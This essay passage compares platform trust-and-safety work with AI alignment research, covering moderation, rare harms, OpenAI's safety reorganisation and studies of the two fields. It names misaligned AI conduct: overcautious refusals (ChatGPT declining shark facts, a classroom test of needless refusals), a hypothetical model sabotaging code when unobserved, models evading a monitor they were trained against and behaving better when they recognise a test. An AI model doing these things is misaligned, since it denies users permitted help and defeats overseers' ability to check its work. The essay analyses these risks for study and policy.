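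Generative AI gives attackers new ways to adapt. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) held six-hour workshops with 43 experts on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants in all five areas expected AI to help attackers first and defenders later. Child safety shows why the first stage worries them. In 2023, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse images received a million reports in one day because of a single viral meme. Its staff coped only because software could group the copies. The software could not group a million newly generated images in the same way, because each would be different.

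Rules can also miss harm when nobody is trying to evade them. Ravi Iyer, who worked on moderation at Meta, told the *Scaling Laws* podcast that the company achieved a low count of hate speech partly because it had decided what counted. People kept reporting harm that the definition left out. For example, people often stir up hatred against a group by publicising a real crime committed by one of its members, which a rule against hateful language won't catch. Iyer therefore prefers to ask users whether anyone has bullied them. He would also make abuse harder, for instance by limiting how many strangers a new account can contact.

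AI companies need both lessons. A fixed list of harmful requests soon becomes a poor test of a chatbot, because people change how they phrase their requests. A low rate of policy violations is weak evidence that a product is safe if the company wrote the policy without asking users what had harmed them. Alignment researchers understand the first problem well, since they try to evade their own monitors. They have less practice with the second, which requires talking to large numbers of users.

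### Twelve reviewers, one policy

Companies usually find it easier to agree on a value than to apply it consistently thousands of times. Willner made this argument in a talk at Harvard, which Prithvi Iyer published as *Transcript* (2024). When Facebook first outsourced decisions about nudity to India, its instructions listed several forbidden things and then told reviewers to remove anything else that was "sexually explicit". The reviewers began taking down photos of people kissing and holding hands. They had followed the instructions, but the phrase meant something different to them.

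Experience and education didn't solve the problem. Willner described twelve full-time Facebook employees who had spent a year reporting images of child sexual abuse. Facebook asked them to independently sort images into those to report and those not to report. They agreed about 40 per cent of the time.

That figure probably makes the reviewers sound less accurate than they were. Willner presumably meant that all twelve gave the same answer on 40 per cent of the images, since even two people tossing coins would agree on half of them. If each reviewer independently gives the right answer with probability *r*, all twelve are right with probability *r*¹². Setting this equal to 0.4 gives *r* ≈ 0.93, so each reviewer could have been right 93 per cent of the time, which is respectable for one person. But a company that applied the same policy to a million images at that accuracy would make about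 70,000 mistakes, on a subject where most people would expect everyone to agree.

Policy writers have learned some ways to cope with this. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described writing rules broad enough to cover many cases but specific enough for a large workforce, or software, to apply. Willner said a usable policy can be at most five or six pages long, because reviewers can't hold more than that in mind while making a thousand decisions a day. Even then, most reviewers read the rules once, form a rough idea of what will keep them out of trouble, and work from that.

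Alignment researchers face the same difficulty when they train models on people's ratings, because the model also learns the raters' inconsistencies. Replacing human raters with a model doesn't remove the need for clear instructions. Willner recalled that ChatGPT at first refused to give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad. The model had applied a sensible value to the wrong cases, as the reviewers in India had done.

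This is the practitioners' best evidence that their knowledge matters to alignment as well as to customer service. It also shows the limits of that knowledge, because the shark problem arose at a company where Willner ran trust and safety. Part of his remedy came from machine learning. Within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, he and a few engineers had it reading a written policy and matching his decisions more than 90 per cent of the time. That could spare people a great deal of tedious and upsetting work. Someone still has to write the policy and notice when Willner's judgement, which the model copies, is wrong.

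### One conversation in ten million

Platform staff are used to thinking about harms so rare that a developer might never see one. A product with enough users can still produce such harms every day. If a billion people each had one conversation a day with a chatbot, and one conversation in ten million put somebody's life at risk, the company would have about 100 such conversations a day, or 36,500 a year.

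Testing before release would probably miss a problem that occurs in one in ten million conversations. A team that tried 10,000 realistic conversations would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing a case. Ruling out that rate would take about 30 million conversations. The company would learn of the problem from its users, so it would need people ready to respond on the day of release.

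Finding the 100 cases takes far more work than handling them. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless conversations would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day. If each flag takes five minutes to review, the company would need about 105 people working eight-hour shifts each day, or nearly 150 employees working five days a week. They would also need training, managers and somebody to call when a case is urgent.

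Appeals add to the workload. Anthropic received about 2,200 a day in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would occupy 46 people every day of the week. A company can automate some of the reviews, but someone wrongly banned by software may not be reassured if the same software rejects their appeal.

Figures for rare harms are hard to find. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, the host cited an OpenAI survey in which companionship or emotional reliance made up 1.9 per cent of uses, and suggested keeping that in perspective. Ravi Iyer replied that 1.9 per cent of ChatGPT's 700 million users was "a lot of people". That would be 13.3 million, but the survey measured the share of uses, so the number of people could be higher or lower depending on how often each of them uses the chatbot this way. Most of those uses are presumably harmless. Iyer's point still holds, because if even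 one in a thousand of 13.3 million people came to harm, that would be 13,300 people.

AI companies were slow to build trust-and-safety teams. *Generative AI regulation can learn from social media regulation* (2024) observed that they had nothing on the scale of the social media companies' teams for child abuse images, election misinformation or young people's wellbeing. A smaller team may have been reasonable when chatbots had fewer users, but a company with a billion users probably needs a large one.

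### Insularity

Academic researchers also accuse AI safety researchers of ignoring neighbouring fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about extinction built their own training programmes, funders and publishing venues. Universities had dismissed their subject as fringe, and academic publishing was too slow for people who expected human-level AI within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world".

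Transformer argues that the result was weaker scrutiny and too much agreement. Its criticism is more credible because its main funder is also one of the largest funders of AI safety research. According to David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, one reason AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Specialists in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability "reinvent" existing methods. Trust-and-safety practitioners make almost exactly the same complaint about their own methods.

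The article is mostly about distance from universities, though, and never mentions trust and safety. It ends by urging the field to engage with the world beyond its bubble, which could include platform staff. Closer ties with universities alone would do little for Boucher, because much of what platform staff know has never appeared in a journal. Some of the habits the article describes would also keep platform staff out. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently been choosing members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Choosing people this way would tend to exclude a fraud investigator from a marketplace, whom alignment researchers usually wouldn't know.

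The need to work quickly is a fair excuse for avoiding a slow journal, but it doesn't explain why a researcher at an AI company wouldn't ask a colleague in trust and safety, a conversation that might take an afternoon.

### When the adversary is the model

Alignment researchers can reply that platform methods assume a human adversary and visible harm. Stamos's own teaching material supports them, since it separates harm caused by the AI from harm caused by a person using it. Vykhrest accepts that alignment and interpretability raise new technical problems, and Henry Ajder, an AI expert whom Callegari quotes, speaks only of the platform lessons "which do translate".

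Suppose a model learns to put subtle flaws into code whenever it predicts with high confidence that nobody will check. Its users like the code, so they don't file reports and would say in a survey that they were satisfied. The company has no account to ban. If it withdraws the model, it may train another with the same fault, because it doesn't know what caused the first one. Reviewers could agree on a policy against sabotage and still fail to recognise sabotage in the code. The reply is therefore right about hidden faults of this kind, and the company needs researchers who can examine the model itself.

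The practitioners' warning about adaptation does apply to alignment. If developers train a model against a particular monitor, the model may learn to avoid detection rather than to behave, much as users learned to misspell slurs to evade filters. Experience with appeals and crisis lines has no such parallel in alignment.

Some platform tools work less well on chatbots even when the adversary is human. The Forum AI essay points out that most conversations involve one user and one model, so there are no patterns of resharing to detect. Companies can still look for coordinated behaviour across accounts, but they have to rely much more on what people write. This weakens the promise in the World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots* (2025) that companies can apply proven methods "without reinventing the wheel". They may be able to keep their existing procedures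 for illegal images or emergencies, but they will need new ways to recognise a harmful relationship that develops over months of private conversation.

The reply does not justify ignoring trust and safety in products that people already use. Fraudsters are human adversaries, and a suicidal user's distress is often visible to anyone who reads the conversation. Several practitioners also want changes in the model itself. Ravi Iyer would address flattery in the model instead of trying to catch its effects afterwards, and the Forum AI essay recommends spending most of the money on training, with filters as a last resort. Those changes require alignment researchers' skills, but people who know how users get hurt are needed to decide what the model should do.

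### The platforms' own record

One could also reasonably ask why AI companies should take advice from an industry with such a poor record. Meta admitted that people had used its service to incite violence against Myanmar's Rohingya population, as members of its Oversight Board recall in Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn from Social Media's Tribulations*. According to Jackson's *Considering Trust and Safety's Past, Present and Future* (2025), many scholars think trust and safety has recently reached a turning point, mostly for the worse. How much this counts against the practitioners depends on whether platforms failed because nobody knew how to do better or because companies wouldn't pay for it.

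Willner thinks harm persists mainly because companies lack the ability to stop it. People ask why Mark Zuckerberg doesn't stop the harm on Facebook, assuming that he could, but Willner thinks companies have far less control than that because "we're bad at content moderation". Blackwell blames the companies. In workshops she held, 33 people who work on moderation, inside and outside technology companies, largely agreed on what good moderation looks like. She concludes that a lack of investment, poor treatment of workers and the pursuit of growth prevent companies from achieving it.

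There is evidence for both. The twelve Facebook reviewers were full-time staff with a year's experience, so low pay and high turnover can't explain why they disagreed. On the other side, Elon Musk halved Twitter's workforce after buying the company in 2022 and cut nearly a third of its trust-and-safety team. Blackwell reports that the average share of hate speech on the site quadrupled in the following weeks. That suggests the team had been limiting hate speech, although Musk also restored more than 6,000 banned accounts, which would have increased it even with a full staff.

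Neither Willner's view nor Blackwell's is a reason for alignment researchers to ignore platform veterans. If Willner is right, AI companies shouldn't expect veterans to solve their problems, but veterans can still tell them which methods have already failed. On Blackwell's view, hiring veterans will achieve little unless executives give them money and authority.

There is reason to doubt how well the trust-and-safety profession can defend its work under pressure. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* describes waiting more than half a year for one of the field's leaders to object publicly after Meta and other platforms cut back their safety efforts. The wait had not ended by TrustCon in 2025. Fear of losing a job may explain much of the silence. Ravi Iyer doubts that most trust-and-safety workers would ask companies simply to hire more of them, because they know that moderation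 alone can't solve the problem. He would tell Altman to stop trying to make people use the product more, which is a decision for executives.

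## The case for joining the two groups

Some AI researchers think that trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers do the same job for harms of different severity. Both groups try to stop a model from doing things its makers would regret, and a company that can't keep a chatbot from misleading customers seems unlikely to keep a much stronger model from misleading its developers. This is a convincing reason to share tools and run joint projects, but a weaker reason to put everyone under one manager, who might settle disagreements that senior executives should hear about.

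### Casper's reply to Christiano

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, accepted Christiano's warning that annoying chatbots could give alignment a bad name, but objected to the broader idea that work on existential risk has nothing in common with work on AI's present uses. Those uses included self-driving cars, recommender systems, search engines, weapons, cybersecurity and the misuse of image generators. A trust-and-safety team would handle only a few of these, so Casper's post is more about fields of research than departments.

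Casper first made the moral argument that harm short of extinction also matters, for the same reasons that health and animal welfare do. One commenter agreed but thought near-term problems should still get attention according to their size, how neglected they are and the chance of solving them. Recommender systems were a good candidate by those criteria, because huge numbers of people use them and companies have little incentive to fix them.

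Casper also expected present work to produce methods that researchers could reuse. A safe self-driving car has to detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation, and a good recommender system has to distinguish what people really want from what they seem to want. Casper found it hard to imagine solving such problems without learning something useful for more dangerous systems.

The post also made an argument about allies. Several sympathetic outsiders had told Casper that alignment researchers seemed dismissive of their work, and a deep-learning researcher commented that the community felt cliquey. Another commenter wanted more distance, arguing that the people building AI regard many near-term safety campaigners as "annoying scolds" and might listen more to researchers who kept away from those campaigners. Someone else replied that researchers should agree with good work and disagree with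 bad work, because keeping away from people for tactical reasons looks dishonest. That seems the better advice for colleagues in one company, who can check whether each other's methods work.

Christiano replied that he agreed with the most important claims, but he wanted people to judge his research by its actual purpose. He was working on "mechanistic anomaly detection", which aims to detect when a model reaches its answer through an unusual internal process. A reviewer who thought the method was for preventing car crashes would find many of his technical choices strange, and he feared that trying to satisfy such a reviewer would distort the research. He also did not expect much help from recommender systems, because they have to infer subtle human preferences and he cared about very simple ones.

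Casper was surprised by the idea that a tool for finding hidden misalignment would be useless on today's models. He argued that any misaligned model behaves badly on some inputs, so a method that finds those inputs should find ordinary faults too. Another commenter offered a counterexample, a lie detector that compares a model's knowledge with its reports. When a self-driving car crashes, it usually lacks the knowledge to drive safely, so the comparison would reveal nothing. Casper answered that the detector used contrastive probing, which compares a model's internal activity on opposing statements, and that researchers could use similar probes to look for other things.

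They eventually traced the disagreement to whether research makes probing more reliable in general, which helps with many systems, or refines it for detecting lies, which helps mainly with systems that can lie. Cars were therefore a poor test case for an AI company. A chatbot can give a customer an answer its internal activity contradicts, so even a specialised lie detector could be useful in the product. Christiano himself thought deliberately attacking models to find their failures could plausibly serve both purposes.

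One commenter accepted all of Casper's reasons but said those reasons didn't support the post's title, because problems such as detecting deception in advanced systems still needed their own community. Casper agreed, explained that "separate" had meant "disjoint", and described the two fields as overlapping circles. Casper was therefore arguing that distinct groups should cooperate, which they could do within a company without merging.

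### What joining could mean

Suppose criminals learn to trick a shopping agent, an AI that buys things for its user, into revealing card numbers. A company could join its two groups in several ways to deal with this.

The company could give investigators and researchers one reporting line. The same executive would control both budgets and could order a repair, but the two groups might still never meet. It could also form a mixed project team. An investigator would bring examples of the trick, a researcher would retrain the agent, and both would then return to their own managers. Or it could build a shared profession, with common training and career grades. Investigators might then know enough about training to test the repair, and the company could promote both groups on one scale.

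Each arrangement can exist without the others. Two groups can share a vice-president but have unequal pay and no common projects, or they can work together daily under different vice-presidents.

Boaz Barak's Harvard course, which spends a week on content policy, shows what shared training might look like. Yang and Crosier Samuel describe the class considering a Facebook post that quoted the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels. Facebook's moderators had removed it under a rule against praising or supporting dangerous organisations, and users appealed, saying the post was a warning about false information. The students split almost evenly. They then voted on which images an AI should be willing to generate and tried to write rules that matched their votes, but all the rules had loopholes. Exercises like these can teach a future alignment researcher how hard it is to write down what a model should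 do. Learning to run an investigation would take far longer, and people who take the same course can still go into different careers.

### The same tools

Ziad Reslan, who works on product policy at OpenAI, told the Harvard class that chatbots typically pair model policies with classifiers that send a tiny fraction of conversations, such as one about an imminent attack, to a person. An alignment researcher who wants to catch an AI agent hiding its mistakes needs much the same system: a written description of the behaviour, a model to detect it, a threshold for flagging it, and someone to read what is flagged.

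Moderation is also coming to depend on alignment. The Berkman Klein Center's *Automating Content Policy*, an announcement of a talk with Dave Willner, describes systems that take in a company's policy documents and make millions of classifications in an hour. A moderator who uses such a system needs it to follow the policy as written, even in cases its writers didn't foresee, and getting a model to do that is an alignment problem.

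An experiment in the same Harvard class suggests why policy writers need people who can train models. Hugh Van Deventer compared two versions of a small DeepSeek model, one of which had extra safety training. He gave them anything from no instructions to 30 rules and measured how often they refused harmless requests. Vague instructions or none tended to produce more needless refusals, but the model mattered much more than the instructions. The same pattern appeared in other safety-trained models. This was a classroom exercise, and it tested refusals rather than dangerous behaviour. Still, it suggests that a company can't rely on better rules alone to fix a model's behaviour.

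The two fields sometimes work on the same problem. A commenter on Casper's post pointed out that Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had worked on stopping a language model from describing physical harm. Academics studying safe language generation had long worked on such problems for more immediate reasons.

These examples support mixed project teams and some common training. They give little reason to put both groups under one boss, since two departments can use the same software. Sharing tools can also make both groups miss the same cases. Two independent monitors that each miss 10 per cent of bad cases will together miss about 1 per cent, but if both groups rely on the same monitor, they still miss 10 per cent.

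### Learning from products in use

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the Financial Times that combining research with deployment improves the science by speeding up feedback (quoted in TechBriefly, 2026). Chen was defending a company that had been moving resources towards ChatGPT, but his point is sound. Users do things that testers don't think of, and trust-and-safety staff are often the first to get reports of what happened. Alignment researchers who can see those reports, with users' identities removed, have better material to work with than if they had to invent every test.

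OpenAI calls its version of this "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems in steps and fixing the problems that appear in use. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, resigned and criticised the method in The Atlantic in October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" and that their scale was growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

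Learning from failures works better when the damage can be repaired than when it could be permanent. Suppose the first release of a new kind of system has a 20 per cent chance of a serious failure, and the company learns enough from each release to halve the chance for the next. However many releases it makes, it should expect fewer than 0.4 serious failures in total (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.05 and so on). That may be tolerable if the company can repair the damage. But if a single failure could be permanent, the chance of at least one matters more. Over many releases that chance is about 35 per cent, and learning can't remove most of it because more than half comes from the first release, before the company has learned anything.

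The idea that the two groups do one job at different levels of severity is least convincing for dangerous systems. Better feedback from products helps with sycophancy, fraud and small deceptions, and it may reveal early forms of something worse, but it can't replace showing beforehand that a dangerous system will behave safely. Robinson, whose job was preparing products for launch, wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Sutskever had used the same comparison to distinguish alignment from trust and safety.

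### Who can stop a launch

People who favour a single reporting line can argue that one senior leader would have a better chance of stopping a dangerous launch. Trust-and-safety staff might be moderately worried about fraud, and alignment researchers moderately worried about deception, with neither concern enough to justify a delay on its own. Someone responsible for both could add the two concerns together. That person might also join the discussion earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that when OpenAI merged its safety and research teams in July 2026, Chen told staff that safety needed an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

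Whether one leader is more effective than two depends on how the company treats objections. Suppose two heads each have a 50 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous launch, independently of each other. If either objection is enough, the company stops the launch 75 per cent of the time. If executives act only when both heads object, they stop it 25 per cent of the time. A single head with the same judgement would stop it 50 per cent of the time, so merging the two posts helps if the company ignores lone objectors but does harm if it listens to them.

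It also matters who the single leader reports to. OpenAI's safety teams report to Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research and safety, and *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* points out that Glaese reports to Chen. A safety team that wants to delay a model must then persuade the people responsible for developing it. Critics cited by The Next Web argue that such a team has less independence, and less power to delay or block a product, than one that reports separately. They have some reason for concern, because Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter, according to WIRED.

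WIRED notes in Glaese's favour that she was already head of alignment before becoming vice-president, and so knows the subject. A company can also give the power to stop a launch to someone outside the reporting line. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that makes the final decision on releasing new models, according to Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

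Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable. He also wanted the rest of the world to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

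The committee can overrule a research head only if it knows about the problem. Its independence helps much less if everything it reads has passed through the executive whose launch it may stop. A company with one reporting line would therefore need to let both alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff take concerns directly to the board.

### Laws for present harms

Casper thought that laws against today's harms could later restrain more dangerous systems. Rules on discriminatory AI would establish what counts as harm and how people can seek redress. They would also bring bureaucracy that puts "filters and obstacles" in the way of risky releases, and Casper argued that this is good for safety if audits and delay are. Rules on AI weapons would set national and international precedents for dealing with deadly AI.

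Christiano answered that the right rules for catastrophic risk were extremely different from those for weapons or discrimination. He thought some repurposing might be possible but was more interested in working on the relevant rules directly.

How well a law carries over from one group's work to the other's probably depends on whether it acts before or after harm occurs. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, decided that the Goebbels post should stay up. It could correct the mistaken removal because a company can put a post back, but a later review could not undo a catastrophe. Powers to demand information carry over more easily. The Next Web reports that 42 state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and have served a subpoena about advertising, user data and internal policies. Those subjects are mostly ordinary consumer protection, but officials who already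 know how to get documents from an AI company would be better prepared to seek evidence about a more dangerous model.

Older laws can also fit AI badly. Section 230, an American law from 1996, freed technology companies from liability for what their users post, which, according to Reslan's talk, allowed a new generation of platforms to emerge. But a chatbot company's own product writes the answers, and the company hosts few user posts. Trust-and-safety staff know how the older rules work in practice and alignment researchers know what a future model might do, so a company's policy staff should consult both, which they could do without changing anyone's manager.

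### Deadlines and disagreements

A merged team may let urgent incidents crowd out slow research. Robinson describes launches as another source of pressure, complaining, as The News International reports, that OpenAI rushed from one to the next with too little room for care. Twelve launches over his three and a half years there would average one every three and a half months. But keeping the two groups apart would not make launches less frequent.

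The head of a joint department can also hide a disagreement unintentionally. Suppose the trust-and-safety staff think a model is ready, but the alignment researchers have found that it behaves better when it recognises a test. The head might reasonably recommend a launch with extra monitoring. If executives see only that recommendation, they may not learn that the alignment researchers wanted to wait. A written record of the dissent would fix much of this problem if someone senior reads it.

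The head's background also matters. Johannes Heidecke led OpenAI's safety systems for two years until the 2026 merger. He had worked on alignment, reward systems and tests for dangerous capabilities, so he could probably follow a researcher's objection more easily than a fraud investigator's.

Groups can lose influence without a merger, too. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained at the company. He thought those who left had been "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. More recently, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, though the company disputes this (Constantin, 2026).

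A company could address these worries by reserving resources that the department's head can't move. OpenAI tried this in 2023, when it promised 20 per cent of its computing power to the superalignment team, but according to press reports the team never received that much. The pledge also didn't cover staff time, so it would not have stopped a manager from assigning researchers to the next launch. A company that joined the two groups would need to reserve posts as well, and require the board's consent before anyone could reassign them.

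## How separate the two communities are, and whether their concerns compete

The arguments for joining or separating the two groups rely partly on two testable claims, that the two communities seldom work together and that attention to one kind of harm takes attention away from the other. The evidence comes from academic papers, surveys of AI experts and experiments on the public, and does not cover employees of AI companies. Most of it compares AI safety scholars with AI ethics scholars. AI safety scholars are a good stand-in for alignment researchers, and some are alignment researchers themselves, but AI ethics scholars are a poor stand-in for trust-and-safety staff.

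### Who writes papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 for any of 216 keywords typical of safety or ethics research, then used a language model to discard irrelevant matches. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 609, or fewer than one in ten, contained keywords from both fields.

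They then built a network linking authors who had written a paper together and measured its homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. Of all the ties, 83.1 per cent joined two people from the same field. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5 per cent joined two safety authors, and of those involving an ethics author, 68.2 per cent joined two ethics authors.

The overall figure is higher than the figure for either field because a tie between the fields counts once in the overall figure but lowers the figure for both fields. For every 100 ties within safety, the percentages imply about 77 within ethics and 36 between the fields, so 177 of the 213 ties, or 83 per cent, are within a field. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, only about half of the ties would be within a field. Scholars therefore form ties between the fields about a third as often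 as chance would predict.

That arithmetic works out so neatly only if the calculation used two groups. But 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers in the collection had used keywords from both fields. The calculation seems to have left these people out or assigned each to one group, and either choice would hide a lot of mixing.

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people hold the two fields together. They found the best-connected 5 per cent of authors on 88.1 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between safety authors and ethics authors. (Their abstract gives a similar figure for 5 per cent of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) However, the figure was still 86.4 per cent when they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, because in most networks the best-connected people lie on most of the short routes. Removing the 100 best-connected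 authors raised homophily by less than three percentage points.

The number of people who can reach the other field at all is a better sign of distance. Within five steps, 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5 per cent after the shuffle. The two fields are separated, but not completely.

### Four ways of dealing with the other field

Co-authorship shows who works together, but not how people treat each other's arguments. To study this, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, scored papers on how directly they discuss the other field's positions and how far they combine the concerns of both fields. Combining a high or low score on each scale gives four forms of engagement.

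| Form of engagement | Discusses the other field's positions? | Combines both fields' concerns? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Yes | No | 32 |
| Disengagement | No | No | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |

In radical confrontation, people try to discredit the other field. An ethics paper might argue that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that current systems lack, while a safety researcher might dismiss ethicists as people who deny what AI can do. Such attacks can expose weak assumptions, but they often turn personal. Disengagement means ignoring the dispute and doing one's own work. This saves time but doesn't correct either side's stereotypes of the other.

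Under compartmentalised coexistence, the two fields share a conference or a report, but one handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other. This helps them present a united front to regulators, but problems that involve both fields can go unnoticed. A company whose trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers share a vice-president but never meet would be an example. Critical bridging requires people from both fields to state where they disagree and still work together on a particular problem, for instance by designing a test that both sides would accept. It doesn't require them to merge or adopt each other's values.

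The counts cover 3,536 papers, of which 95.4 per cent fell under disengagement. A language model scored the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of them themselves. Their agreement with the model was at first only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final figures are not fully independent. The overall finding of disengagement is probably still right, because 75 per cent of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

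"Disengagement" is a harsh term for much of this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their count includes any paper with little discussion of the other field. A researcher studying how a neural network stores facts has no particular reason to discuss facial recognition. Less than 1 per cent of papers showed open hostility, which was more than four times as likely in ethics papers as in safety papers.

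### Shared problems and different evidence

The two fields share several problems despite their separate networks. Both study why an AI system's decisions are hard to explain, whether benchmarks measure what people think they measure, and how people misuse AI. Only ethics papers deal with recourse, meaning what someone can do after an automated decision goes against them, such as appealing an account ban. Safety papers are almost alone in dealing with outsiders who tamper with an AI's reward signal, and with models whose written reasoning differs from how they reached their answers.

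Papers that engage with the other field's positions tend to discuss whose values an AI should follow and almost never cover technical defences. About a fifth of the disengaged papers were about making models robust, including against deliberate attack, but none of the 91 bridging or confrontational papers were. The pattern is probably different inside an AI company, because trust-and-safety staff and alignment researchers both have to deal with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Robustness would therefore be one of the first subjects where they need each other.

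The two fields' safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model against marginalised groups, and they recommend studying such conflicts systematically. A company could do this more easily than a university because it runs all its safeguards on the same model and can see which users they affect.

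The survey by Bo and colleagues suggests that the specialists disagree more about how to study harms than about which harms matter. Participants rated four scenarios: programmers losing their skills, smaller languages dying out, human extinction, and biased AI decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers gave similar ratings for how serious the risks were. The only clear difference was that governance researchers thought the harms were closer at hand.

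Sociotechnical and technical researchers differed more over research on people, such as interviews, surveys and experiments. For serious harms that are already happening, sociotechnical researchers rated these methods 0.74 points more useful than computational ones on a five-point scale. Technical researchers also preferred them, but by only 0.42 points. The preference was 0.33 points smaller for future harms, so technical researchers would rate the two kinds of method almost equally useful for a risk like extinction. That is reasonable, because researchers can't interview the victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

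Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration with other specialisms. Cost may explain some of their reluctance to study people. One of the 17 interviewees said a computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. An interviewee from the normative group, which includes philosophers, had found that between the groups "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

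Only seven of the 93 survey respondents and one interviewee worked in industry. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so people who avoid the other field were probably less likely to take part. Eight of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* in 2023 and early 2024 called their field too insular, and two of those eight were referring to its relations with AI ethics. Another of the 17 interviews touches on work the two communities share. In it, Adam Gleave said that stopping a language model from saying toxic things is "a great benchmark" for alignment, and toxic language is one of the things trust-and-safety staff know most about.

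### What AI companies publish

The closest evidence on companies comes from their research papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) draws on 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and six American universities. Of these papers, 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. Keyword searches found that about 4 per cent of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects of AI products, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The universities' share was 6 per cent, so they also neglected these topics.

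Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, which are central to trust and safety. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk, but counting papers can't separate these causes or rule out a simpler one. Trust-and-safety teams have good reasons not to publish, since a detailed account of a filter would help people get past it. The count is also poor evidence of how many people do each job, because a company could employ hundreds of moderators who write no papers and twenty researchers who write one a month. Still, an alignment researcher who relied on published papers would learn very little about moderation, and would have to ask a colleague.

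### What divides the experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think future systems will have no goals of their own, people can always switch them off, and others exaggerate the risk of catastrophe. The rest see AI as an uncontrollable agent that will come to protect itself and seek control. The split resembles the difference between treating people who misuse a product as the threat and treating the product itself as the threat, although Field did not survey trust-and-safety staff as a group.

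The largest differences were between safety researchers and everyone else. On a five-point scale, safety researchers' average agreement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly was 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. But the clusters are not cleanly separated. Of all respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

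Field suggests that some of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would seek certain things, such as its own survival, because they would help it reach that goal. People who knew the term better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in their answers. Worry could also be what leads people to learn the term, since those who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also had respondents read a short passage about AI, which for most of them was about its dangers, and it had no clear effect on their views. This is evidence against the idea that explaining the arguments would bring the camps together.

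The sample was small, with a response rate of about 10 per cent. It included roughly ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. About 18 respondents worked in industry.

Other surveys of what worries experts most don't show two camps either. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that most concerned them for the years to 2030. The most common picks were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random picks would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so even the top risks got only about twice that. The top three include work for both preparedness teams and trust-and-safety teams.

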